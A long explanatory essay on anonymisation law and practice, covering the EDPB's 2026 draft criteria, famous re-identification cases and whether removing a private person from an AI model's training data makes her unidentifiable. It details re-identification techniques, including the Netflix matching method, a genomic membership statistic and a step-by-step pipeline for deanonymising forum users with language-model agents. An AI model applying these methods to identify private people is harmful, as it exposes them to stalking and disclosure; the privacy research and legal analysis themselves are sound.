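The Board notes that most known identification techniques need few resources and work on ordinary computers, so cost and time matter mainly when the additional information is scattered or hard to find. Mara's former partner already has the photographs, so cost and time give her little protection.

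The Board's list of people and organisations who might identify someone includes friends, partners and colleagues, as well as rogue employees, investigative journalists, domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, companies that exploit legal loopholes, and cybercriminals. An assessor doesn't have to consider all of them every time, but they can work together. The Board gives the example of a business partner that lacks the skill to re-identify people in a file but could easily hire someone who has it, and counts the technique as available to that partner. Similarly, a person's former partner who can't program could pay a programmer.

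The EDPB warns against relying on lack of motivation, so an organisation cannot simply assume that nobody would bother to identify a private person like Mara. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and people also identify others by accident or because somebody forces them to. The Board does let an assessor consider how far the value of the identified data would offset the effort of identifying someone, and what risks the person doing it would run. This distinction is sensible because an assessor can roughly check that a data broker has little to gain from identifying one amateur runner, but cannot check that her former partner has lost interest in her.

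Legal prohibitions count for more, because the Board generally assumes that people obey the law. It drops this assumption if there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. Such evidence might be that nobody enforces the ban, that people gain from breaking it, that the data is poorly protected, or that others have broken the same ban in comparable situations. In the Board's example, a media company gives a local authority a file in which people can be identified only by combining it with records on the company's own servers. The file is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for hackers outside the EU, who might intercept it and break into the company's outdated servers. For a removed face, past behaviour is not reassuring, since people have made fake sexual images of private individuals in places where doing so is a crime.

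The EDPB gives contracts even less weight. It does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law, even if it binds the parties. It accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures and wants them to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable, because the parties can revise or ignore them. A clause in a model's licence that forbids users to recreate real people is a contractual ban.

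All these judgements can go out of date because the likelihood of identification usually rises as techniques improve and more information becomes available. The Board also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. It recommends safety margins and calls periodic reassessment good practice, which is weaker than a fixed duty to repeat the assessment. An organisation that never reassesses still bears the risk of relying on an outdated judgement.

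### Rules that may still change

The EDPB's draft was open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The parts that repeat court rulings will probably stay in the final version. The Board can more easily revise its advice on motivation and contracts, which relies less on those rulings.

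The current revision of the GDPR began with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would have written the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by reasonable means, and would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. This would have undone much of *Scania*. The advertising company could have passed a model on even if its customers could recognise Mara, as long as it couldn't do so itself.

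The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that the proposals "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that the new definition was missing from a leaked draft by the member states dated 20 February 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a Truth on the Market article that favours the reform, regretted that it was also missing from a compromise text of 21 May.

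The member states' governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, have looked at clarifying pseudonymisation rather than changing the definition. A Council working paper proposed a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text. It would also have the EDPB issue an opinion on when coding data effectively prevents others from identifying people. The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Final negotiations can start only after Parliament decides. *EDPS v SRB* already gives organisations a good part of what the Commission's definition offered, even if that definition never returns.

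### The British and American tests

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has long judged identifiability from the position of whoever holds the data. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* describes *EDPS v SRB* as bringing EU law closer to that approach. The ICO's best-known contribution is the motivated intruder test, a practical exercise that it set out in a 2012 code of practice and kept in its newer guidance.

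The assessor imagines, or hires, someone who wants to identify a person in the data but starts with no knowledge of them. This intruder is reasonably competent. They can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who could know more. In the 2012 version, they lack specialist skills such as hacking and do not commit burglary to reach data that the holder keeps locked away. If the intruder fails, that is evidence that the data is anonymous.

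The test assumes that the intruder has a motive, which avoids the argument that nobody would bother. It also gives the assessor a procedure to carry out, whereas "means reasonably likely to be used" is only a standard to apply. It is weaker in Mara's case because it assumes an intruder with no prior knowledge. A former partner with a folder of photographs starts with information that a stranger searching the web for clues lacks, so an assessor who is concerned about him has to add him to the exercise.

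In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published its own test in a 2012 privacy report. Data falls outside the FTC's privacy framework if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, publicly commits not to re-identify it, and contractually forbids recipients to re-identify it. Data counts as de-identified if the company has a reasonable level of justified confidence that nobody can reasonably link it to a particular consumer, computer or other device. The FTC also expects the company to monitor whether recipients keep to the contract. California's privacy law uses a similar three-part definition, while a federal law, HIPAA, sets separate rules for health records.

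The FTC makes promises part of the definition, while the EDPB gives them little weight. One practical advantage of the American approach is that when a company breaks a public commitment, the FTC can act against it for deceiving consumers without first proving that anyone could identify Mara.

### Behind an interface, or free to download

Suppose the developer keeps the cleaned image model on its own servers and lets customers use it through a website. The EDPB distinguishes data that anyone can access from data behind appropriate security controls, which only authorised users can reach by reasonable means. The model's weights are protected in this sense, but the pictures it generates are not, because anyone with an account can request them.

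In one of the Board's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patient data on a well-secured system. The institute accepts that the table might leak some day, but it leaves friends and relatives out of its assessment because it considers a leaked copy extremely unlikely to reach people familiar with the patients' private lives. The image developer can't reason this way, because Mara's former partner may already be a customer.

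The interface still helps, because the developer can limit how many pictures each account makes, which directly affects the one-in-a-million calculation, and can repair the model or the filter when somebody finds a gap. If a filter reliably stops her face from coming out, the likelihood of identification might be insignificant for ordinary users even though the weights still encode her face. Suppression could therefore be enough to make her anonymous to those users, but not to the developer, whose engineers can switch off the filter and may still have the captioned photographs. The developer also has to consider a rogue employee or a thief who copies the weights.

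If the developer publishes the weights, nearly all of these safeguards disappear. Everyone on the Board's list could then obtain the model, remove any separate filter and generate as many pictures as their computers allow. By the reasoning in *Scania*, publication could also make the model indirectly personal data for the developer, even if the developer had deleted the photographs and could no longer recognise Mara. Reassessment is also much less useful, because the developer can't recall the copies. A certificate for open weights would have to remain valid against people and techniques that the assessor can only guess at.

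The motivated intruder test is easy to run on the website. A tester opens an account, looks up Mara's races and her old employer, talks to people who know her, and then tries prompts. With open weights, it is hard to say what counts as specialist skill. Searching a model for numerical inputs that produce her face took expertise when researchers first did it. Running a published program for it takes much less, and a coding agent can now do most of the remaining work. An assessor who still assumed the intruder of 2012 would underestimate what an ordinary determined person can do with a downloaded model.

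The FTC's conditions suit the website best. The developer can promise not to recreate Mara, ban customers from trying, watch for attempts and close accounts. For open weights, it can formally meet the contractual condition by putting the same ban in the licence, but it has no practical way to monitor people who run the model on their own computers. Protection would then depend almost entirely on the condition that the developer be justifiably confident in the de-identification, and the FTC's test includes no procedure for establishing that confidence in a model.

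## What re-identification cases showed

The legal test requires an assessor to predict what other people know and how hard they will try to identify someone. Organisations have made such predictions for decades, and a few became famous because they were wrong. In these cases the publishers had removed names, released only a sample, published only totals or followed a recognised standard, and each had some reason to think this was enough.

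### Removing the names

In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission, which arranged health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, released insurance claims covering 135,000 patients. It had removed names and addresses but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter register for the city of Cambridge for $20 and compared the two files. She used the three details to find the hospital record of William Weld, the state's governor. She identified one person out of 135,000, according to El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*.

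Sweeney also estimated that these three details are enough to single out 87% of Americans. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, she explained that any unique combination of details, demographic or not, can connect a named file to an unnamed one if it appears in both.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, acknowledges that the Weld case profoundly influenced the American rules for health data. A publisher can comply with HIPAA by following the Safe Harbor standard, which requires it to remove 18 kinds of detail. It may keep only the year of a birth date and at most the first three digits of a ZIP code, so it could not release the combination that exposed Weld.

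Barth-Jones nevertheless disputes how much the case proved. He objects to what he calls "the myth of the perfect population register" (quoted in IAPP's 2012 summary of his paper). A voter register omits everyone who has not registered, so Sweeney could not have ruled out, from the register alone, another patient who was a man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) later quantified this doubt in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They estimated a 58% chance that nobody else shared Weld's three details. If somebody did, it was probably only one other man, and a guess between the two would be right half the time. Across all these possibilities, the match had a 77% chance of being correct. Barth-Jones therefore had a point, because a 77% chance is not a certainty. But if the file had also shown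 that Weld had five children, the chance would have risen to 99.8%.

The internet company AOL made a cruder mistake in 2006, when it put the search histories of more than 650,000 users on a public website. It replaced each user's name with a code, using the same code for all of that person's searches, but left the searches unchanged. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one of the users, who confirmed that the searches were hers. They needed little additional information because she had searched for her town and even her own name. El Emam and colleagues report that AOL's chief technology officer left, and that the company dismissed the person responsible for the release and disclosed no more such data.

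### Releasing only a sample

On 2 October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Netflix assured customers on its website that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find themselves in the data, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of it.

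Narayanan and Shmatikov tested that assurance in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008). They assumed that an attacker knows a few films a subscriber has rated, with approximate ratings and dates. Their program compares these details with every record and adds up the matches, weighting each film by 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it). A match on a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The program selects a record only if its score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

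With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, an attacker could single out 99% of the records. For 68% of them, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Sampling gave little protection to the people in the sample, because when the researchers deleted a target's record and reran the program, it usually reported correctly that the person was missing. The ratings had also been altered only slightly. When the researchers compared the records of two acquaintances with their real rating histories, at most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and at most 5 of 229 for the other.

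Narayanan and Shmatikov tried the attack on strangers using public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many people review films under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated copying, so they tested only a few dozen users. Two of them matched Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best candidate, whereas almost none of the others exceeded 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but coincidence is very unlikely. The researchers could guess at one man's politics and religion from the ratings in his matched Netflix record, although his public reviews did not reveal them.

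The contest continued, and Netflix announced the winner in September 2009, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the FTC.

Australia's federal Department of Health also relied partly on sampling. In August 2016 it published the publicly reimbursed medical and pharmacy bills of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, from 1984 to 2014. It had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and moved every date by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe breaking the encryption of the doctors' numbers in September 2016. The department took the file offline, but in December the researchers told the department that they could also identify patients, without breaking any encryption.

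The researchers had collected facts about well-known Australians from Wikipedia and news stories, such as years of birth, children's birthdays, operations and football injuries. They turned these facts into 43 searches of the file, seven of which each returned exactly one record. They thought that three or four of the seven matches were probably right. The other records could easily belong to somebody similar, because nine in ten Australians were not in the file.

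Moving the dates helped only a little. More than 55,000 mothers were unique by their year of birth and their children's dates of birth. If the department had moved dates by up to 90 days, more than 9,000 would still have been unique, and the errors would have seriously affected many studies of pregnancy.

One match was wrong. A senator had publicly discussed a tuberculosis diagnosis, and the file contained a man of the right age who had been tested for the disease. The researchers were fairly confident of the match until they checked a second government dataset of monthly billing totals for the whole population. It listed four such tests in that state, age range and period, and the record turned out to be another man's. Someone less careful might have attributed decades of a stranger's medical history to the senator.

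The second dataset could also make a match certain. It included 91,522 services that only one person in a given age range had received in a given state and month, with no similar case in the months before and after. For 4,919 of these services, the sample contained a matching record. Anyone who knew that a patient had received one of these 4,919 services could be sure that the matching record was that patient's. Neither dataset included names, and the totals contained no individual histories, but combining the two revealed far more than either did alone.

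The government responded by proposing to make it a crime to re-identify people in its published data. Culnane and colleagues objected that this would discourage researchers from reporting faults, while a health insurer could still secretly match the file against its own customers. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique reimbursement total for that year, so an insurer could often find a customer by adding up that customer's reimbursements. The proposed law had not passed when they published in December 2017.

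An attacker can often tell which matches to trust, even when a dataset covers only a sample of the population. Rocher and colleagues trained a statistical model on small samples, often 1% of a population, to estimate how likely each person was to be unique in the whole population. When the model put this likelihood above 95% for a person in the American census data, it was wrong only about 5% of the time. This weakens the argument, made by companies and some statisticians, that people in an incomplete dataset can plausibly deny that a record is theirs because nobody can be sure of a match.

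They also estimated that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of people in Massachusetts. This figure applies to an attacker who already knows all 15 details about the target, so it does not mean that anybody could identify nearly everyone in an ordinary dataset.

### Publishing only totals

Genetic studies often publish no individual records. A disease study compares patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions in their DNA, and may report only how common each variant is in each group. Geneticists had assumed that nobody could tell from such averages whether a particular person had taken part.

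Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was possible. Their attacker needs the target's own genetic profile and the usual frequency of each variant in a population of similar ancestry. For each position, the attacker calculates

D = |person − population| − |person − group|

where the person's value is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they have no copies of the variant, one or two. If D is positive, the group is closer to the person than the general population is.

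Suppose a woman has two copies of a variant whose usual frequency is 50%. If she is one of 100 people in a group, her presence might raise the group's frequency to 50.5%, so D = 0.500 − 0.495 = 0.005. This value is meaningless by itself, since chance often moves the frequency by several percentage points. However, the attacker can average D over every position, and the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. With 500,000 independent positions, the error would be about 700 times smaller than with one, so even a small consistent shift would be detectable.

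Homer and colleagues tested the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA from people whose profiles they knew. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they detected everyone present with no false alarms, even when a person had contributed well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the only false alarms came from their relatives, so an attacker might be able to identify someone from the profile of a parent or child. The researchers did not look for anyone in a real medical study, but they pointed out that the same calculation works on published totals. If all the members of a group have the same disease, learning that someone belongs to the group reveals their diagnosis.

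The US National Institutes of Health moved many such totals from open websites to controlled access in 2008 and made most of them openly available again a decade later. The attack was a serious warning, but it requires a detailed genetic profile of the target, which an acquaintance would rarely have. Researchers now use the same idea, called membership inference, to judge whether a person's data was in a model's training set.

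### Following a recognised standard

Defenders of de-identification reply that most of these publishers de-identified their data poorly. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 for attacks that had identified real people, and found 14. On average, the attackers had re-identified 26% of the records, or 34% in attacks on health data. But many of the datasets were small, and the true average for all the attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 48%.

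Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met a recognised standard. In one, the attackers confirmed eight matches in British census records. In the other, which the US health department had commissioned, researchers attacked 15,000 health records that met the Safe Harbor standard and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%. The Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix files would all have failed that standard. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that de-identification fails, but they did not conclude that it works. They have a professional interest in the answer. A *Correction* by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) stated that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did paid consulting on de-identification.

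Later researchers also found low risks in some settings. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether an attacker could match a photograph to a person's genome by predicting traits such as appearance from DNA, and found a low average risk in practice. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that researchers have described no additional methods that work when a data holder admits only approved analysts and stops them from bringing in other files. This is good evidence of low risk in secure research facilities, but not in published data.

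In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) set out to answer El Emam's argument with a dataset that experts had prepared carefully. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students from their online course platform, EdX, using k-anonymity to comply with the American law on student privacy. Under this standard, the publisher decides which details an outsider might know, then makes them vaguer or deletes some until at least k people share every combination. With k = 5, each combination should have matched at least five students.

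However, EdX had applied the rule to 17 combinations separately. One was the full list of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the others covered a single course, together with the student's sex, birth year, country and number of forum posts in that course. An attacker who combined them could single out 33,925 students, or 7.1%. Some of these matches were ambiguous because many students had left out their sex or birth year, but 9,125 students remained unique after Cohen allowed for that. The dataset also did not fully meet EdX's own rule, because EdX had deleted some records after checking the course lists, which left 245 students with a list that nobody else shared.

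Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to a LinkedIn search tool and looked for 135 students whose course certificates made them easy to distinguish. Three of them had matching profiles. Cohen was 90–95% confident in these matches but could not contact the students to check. All three had failed to finish a course and had not mentioned this on LinkedIn. The universities later replaced the dataset.

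Three out of 135 is a low success rate, particularly since Cohen had chosen favourable targets. But the three successes do refute the claim that nobody had identified people in data experts had prepared under strict rules. The EdX data may not have met the HIPAA standard El Emam had in mind, and Cohen says only that it arguably did.

Cohen also proved that k-anonymity can leak information even when the publisher treats every detail as something an outsider might know. The proof covers software that hides no more than necessary. Suppose such software has to make two people's records identical and replaces both answers to "over 65?" with a star. It would have left matching answers visible, so one person must be over 65 and the other not. The proof shows that the standard offers no general guarantee, but because it uses specially constructed data, it doesn't show how much a typical dataset leaks.

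### One certain victim or an average rate

The two camps often measure different things. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* simulated an attacker who picks a patient at random, gathers some background knowledge and looks for a match, and repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the average chance of success. Narayanan and Shmatikov said they wanted to know whether someone could breach the privacy of even one subscriber, whatever the average risk.

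Both can be right about the same file. If the rate of 2 in 15,000 held for a dataset as large as the Australian one, an attacker could identify about 390 of its 2.9 million people. A health department may reasonably accept that for the sake of medical research, but the low average rate does not protect those 390 people. Rocher and colleagues similarly point out that even if few people in a population are unique, an attacker can work out which ones are and concentrate on them.

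The famous cases have the opposite weakness. Sweeney looked for a governor, and Culnane and colleagues looked for athletes and politicians whose lives journalists had written about, so their success is weak evidence of the risk to a typical patient. Researchers also carried out 11 of the 14 attacks that El Emam and colleagues reviewed, usually to demonstrate a danger rather than exploit it. Real attackers have little reason to publish, so researchers would rarely hear about their attacks. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about such an attack, in which a banker used loan applications to look for customers in a cancer registry.

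Neither kind of evidence is sufficient for legal purposes. Some people in a dataset can be at risk even when the average is low, and a method that has worked once may still be one that nobody is reasonably likely to use. Mara's risk depends mostly on her former partner, who is not a randomly chosen attacker, and on what he knows.

### Language models as investigators

Until recently, most people who posted anonymously online were protected because identifying them usually took a skilled person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can now do this work.

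The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose real names they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and web links. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, named the wrong person 25 times and made no guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

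A second experiment used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some details redacted to protect the scientists' identities. Li had earlier tested AI agents on 24 of these scientists and identified 6 by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of these names correct, although they could not fully verify them.

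The third experiment worked in the other direction, like a stalker who knows a person's name and wants to find their anonymous account. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their program worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each person's posts or profile revealed about them.
2. The program converted the summaries into embeddings and found the 100 forum users most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
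3. One language model chose the best candidate or none, and a stronger one checked the choice.
4. The stronger model rated its confidence, and the program discarded guesses below a chosen level.

With that level set so that 99% of the remaining guesses were right, the program found 45.1% of the people. A version of the Netflix attack, adapted to use details such as cities, schools and job titles, found 0.1%. The older attack needs information that can be organised in a table, while a language model can use almost anything people mention in passing.

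The results were much weaker when people revealed less. The researchers also split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and the other from specialist film forums, and tried to match them using only the films that people discussed. At a setting where 90% of its guesses were right, the program matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

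Lermen and colleagues warn that these figures may overstate the danger to typical users, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying very hard to hide, and every target in the matching experiments was among the candidates. However, the researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer models will probably do better. The low price may matter more than the exact success rate, because an assessor can no longer assume that hours of detective work will deter an ordinary person when an agent can do it for a few dollars.

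### Errors that a removal claim could repeat

All the publishers underestimated how much other information people had. Netflix gave too little weight to public film reviews, and the Australian health department gave too little to news stories about footballers' injuries. A developer would make the same mistake if it considered only the photographs that Mara's former partner already has, because he can also ask an agent to collect her race results and the local news story in minutes.

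Information about other people can also expose someone. A relative's profile was enough to produce a positive result in Homer's test. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* warns that family patterns can remain in a model's weights after a developer removes one person's genetic data. In Mara's case, a developer might delete the 25 photographs that show her alone but keep the ten that show her with relatives or friends, because it filed those under somebody else's name.

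Several publishers discovered their mistakes after they had lost control of the data. The Australian department took its file offline within weeks, but Culnane and colleagues still identified patients. A developer that has published a model's weights would be in the same position if somebody later found Mara in them.

Averages could mislead here as in the dispute over health data. Researchers often test removal methods on many people or subjects and report one overall score. A method that removes 99 people out of 100 would score very well and still leave one person fully exposed. If that person is Mara, a certificate based on the overall score would be wrong about her, so the developer needs a separate result for each person it claims to have removed.

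Finally, two releases can reveal more together than either does alone, as the two Australian datasets did. The EDPB's draft criteria call this linkage. A developer could repeat EdX's mistake by testing its image and language models separately. The image model might draw an unnamed woman in a red jacket at the harbour race, and the language model might list the women who ran it. Successive versions of one model create a similar problem. If both the original and the cleaned weights are public, anyone can give them the same prompts and look for the largest differences in their outputs, which may show whom the developer tried to remove.

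## Isolation, linkage and inference applied to a model

Isolation, linkage and inference are the three technical criteria that the EDPB's 2026 draft gives assessors for judging whether anyone could identify a person. The Board wrote them for data of every kind, but most of its examples are tables, surveys and statistics. Assessors can learn little about a trained model from isolation and linkage. The inference criterion is more useful because it includes a comparison that closely resembles the retrained reference.

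### How the draft changes the 2014 test

The criteria go back to *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* by the Article 29 Working Party, which the EDPB later replaced. The Working Party named three risks. Singling out is the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual. Linkability is the ability to link at least two records about the same person or group, in one database or across two. Inference is the possibility of deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others.

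Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016), in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, objected that the inference test, read literally, would rule out every useful dataset, because people collect data to infer things from it. A study showing that smokers are three times as likely to die of lung cancer lets us infer something about any particular smoker. They also argued that data can fail the test and still protect people. Their example was RAPPOR, a technique that adds random errors to each person's data. An observer can still pick out individual records, but anyone can plausibly deny what their own record shows.

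The 2026 draft largely accepts both points. Under *No Record Isolation*, the data must not contain a unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single individual. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) summarises *No Linkage* as requiring that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in a different dataset. An assessor can test isolation from the data alone, but testing linkage requires knowing what other datasets exist. For example, a board game shop that removes its customers' names must consider a public website where people list the games they own.

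*No Inference* requires that nobody be able to draw an inference that is both specific and meaningful. The EDPB calls an inference specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under test, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

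Data that passes all three criteria is anonymous. If a dataset fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to investigate further. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the Board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers points to an identifiable person, so the survey can still be anonymous.

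### A model has no rows

If the developer published its training captions as a table, Mara's row, with a red jacket, a harbour race and a date, would probably be unique. Anyone could link it to the race results, so the table would fail both the isolation and linkage tests.

The trained model has no such row, and no weight is known to relate to Mara in particular, so there is nothing to isolate or link. A model that could reproduce her old employer's staff list word for word would pass these two criteria, and so would a model that was never trained on the list. A pass is therefore no evidence that she has been removed.

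An assessor could instead apply the two criteria to what the model produces. If the language model described an unnamed runner who worked for Mara's old employer and took part in the planning dispute, the assessor would have good reason to fail it. But finding no such description in a thousand outputs would prove little, because the next prompt might produce one.

The EDPB deals with models mainly under inference. It describes them as data aggregated to represent correlations between elements of the original information. In its simplest example of how aggregates can reveal individuals, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report puts the pay of five of them at €480,000. Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The Board mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models as an advanced form of this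 kind of inference. If someone prompts a model with what they know about a person and gets something *new* and meaningful, the model fails the No Inference criterion.

The information has to be new, which is easy to overlook in testing. If Mara's former partner types the name of her old employer and the model repeats it, he has learned nothing. He also learns nothing if he uploads her photograph and gets back a similar face. A tester must distinguish between information that came from the weights and information supplied in the prompt.

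Membership inference can also violate the criterion, but membership reveals very little about Mara if the developer trained the model on much of the web.

### Comparing models with and without Mara

Suppose somebody prompts the language model with Mara's name and town, and it correctly outputs the name of her old employer. It may have memorised the staff list, or it may have output the largest employer in town as a likely answer. The answer depends on data about her only in the first case.

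The EDPB illustrates the difference with the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might infer from it that Connor likes green, but the statement itself is not about Connor. Similarly, a bank might use anonymised records of old loans to predict that a new applicant will fail to repay. The applicant was never in those records, so the prediction does not turn the records into data about the applicant.

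To find out whether an inference relies on someone's data, the assessor should ideally trace how the inference was made. If the processing is too opaque for that, the assessor can compare two versions of the data, one made with the person's records and one without. If neither is possible, for example because the original data no longer exists, the holder can presume that the inference did not depend on the person's data if it shows that the inference could have come from general knowledge or information about the population. Others can still rebut this presumption.

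Nobody can reliably trace an answer through billions of weights, so the obvious choice for a model is to compare the results with and without a person's data. A footnote in the draft sets out this comparison formally. D is the original data, A is the anonymisation process and A(D) is the result. D′ is a copy of D without any data relating to one person, whom the Board calls John Smith, and S is one of his attributes. If the inference about S works in the same way for A(D) and A(D′), it must come from other people's data, because D′ contains none of his.

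In Mara's case, D is the training data and S might be the name of her old employer. A covers the original training and any later removal step, so A(D) is the cleaned model. D′ contains nothing about her to remove, so A(D′) is a model that the developer trains in the same way without her data, which is almost exactly the retrained reference.

Acs and colleagues had proposed a similar comparison in 2016, called differential testing. For each person in a dataset, their procedure is:

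1. Anonymise the dataset and use machine learning to predict a sensitive attribute of that person, such as a diagnosis.
2. Remove the person's record, anonymise the rest and predict the attribute again.
3. Compare the two predictions.

Each prediction gives a probability for every possible value, so the comparison can detect a diagnosis's probability rising from 10% to 30% even if the most likely diagnosis stays the same. The data passes if the difference stays below a chosen limit, either on average or, in a stricter version, for the person with the largest difference.

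The EDPB does not set such a limit, and says only that someone's belief should change significantly, enough that the change could affect an action. In its footnote, it also treats A as if it always gave the same result, although training is partly random. An assessor would therefore need several models of each kind, as for the (ε,δ) definition of unlearning. With only one of each, a difference in the answer about Mara's employer could be due to chance.

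Because retraining is expensive, developers will probably want to use the presumption instead, for example by showing that local employment statistics lead to the same guess. The draft does not settle whether the cost of retraining justifies skipping the comparison.

### Everything about Mara, or only what the developer found

D′ leaves out everything that relates to Mara, whoever produced it, including her sister's photographs, a neighbour's post about the planning dispute and any page that describes her without naming her. A practical forget set usually contains only what Mara listed and what the developer's search found.

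Suppose a former colleague's blog post mentions where Mara worked, and nobody added it to the forget set. The developer then asks four versions of the language model for her employer. The figures are invented:

| Version of the model | Probability it gives her real employer |
|---|---|
| Original | 60% |
| Cleaned | 40% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 40% |
| Retrained without anything about Mara, A(D′) | 6% |

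On this question the cleaned model behaves just like the retrained reference, so the developer has succeeded by the usual standard of unlearning. By the EDPB's comparison the developer has failed, because the gap between 40% and 6% comes from data about Mara. The EDPB's standard is closer to what she wants, since it makes no difference to her which page the disclosure came from.

The weakness of the EDPB's version is that nobody can be sure of having built D′. To delete everything about Mara, the developer must first recognise her everywhere she appears in the data. If it overlooks the blog post both when cleaning the model and when building D′, the cleaned model and the supposed A(D′) will both give 40%, and the cleaned model will pass.

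In another respect, the EDPB's comparison is more lenient than the (ε,δ) definition of unlearning, which covers every property of a model, including how well it draws bridges. The No Inference criterion covers only conclusions about Mara that could affect her rights and interests. A removal method that made the model worse at drawing bridges would fail the (ε,δ) definition, but that damage would not affect whether Mara is identifiable.

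### What a gap can reveal

The EDPB points out that people can also infer things from the absence of a value. In its example, a team's members rate their company's culture from 1 to 5, and their manager sees only how many people chose each score. If everyone took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member has a critical view.

Removal can leave a similar gap. If the language model discusses other people in the race results but refuses to discuss Mara, the refusal suggests that somebody asked for her removal. Over-forgetting can also reveal the removed information. Suppose the cleaned model gives her real employer a probability of 0.01%, instead of the 6% in the table, while the other large employers in town get several per cent each. Anyone who can see these probabilities can identify her employer by looking for the large employer with the lowest one.

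A test that only checked whether the model still names her employer would give this model a perfect score. Comparing it with A(D′), the model trained without her data, would reveal the problem, because the trick works on the cleaned model but not on A(D′). Researchers have built attacks that look for such traces.

A developer can hide a refusal by refusing the same questions about all private individuals. Hiding the trace in the probabilities is harder, because the developer has to match 6% rather than zero and can't know that figure without A(D′) or a good estimate of it.

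### One success is enough, unless nobody can recognise it

Because the EDPB requires anonymity for every person in a dataset, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one of them. However, the attacker must have enough confidence in the result to treat that person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation. The method gives a reliable answer for just one employee, but because the attacker can only guess which one, this does not violate No Inference.

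The same could be true of a model. Suppose someone asks it where 1,000 people work, and it answers each time in the same confident tone. Ten answers come from memorised pages and the rest are guesses, most of them wrong. If the person asking has no way to tell those ten from the rest, they have little reason to rely on any single answer.

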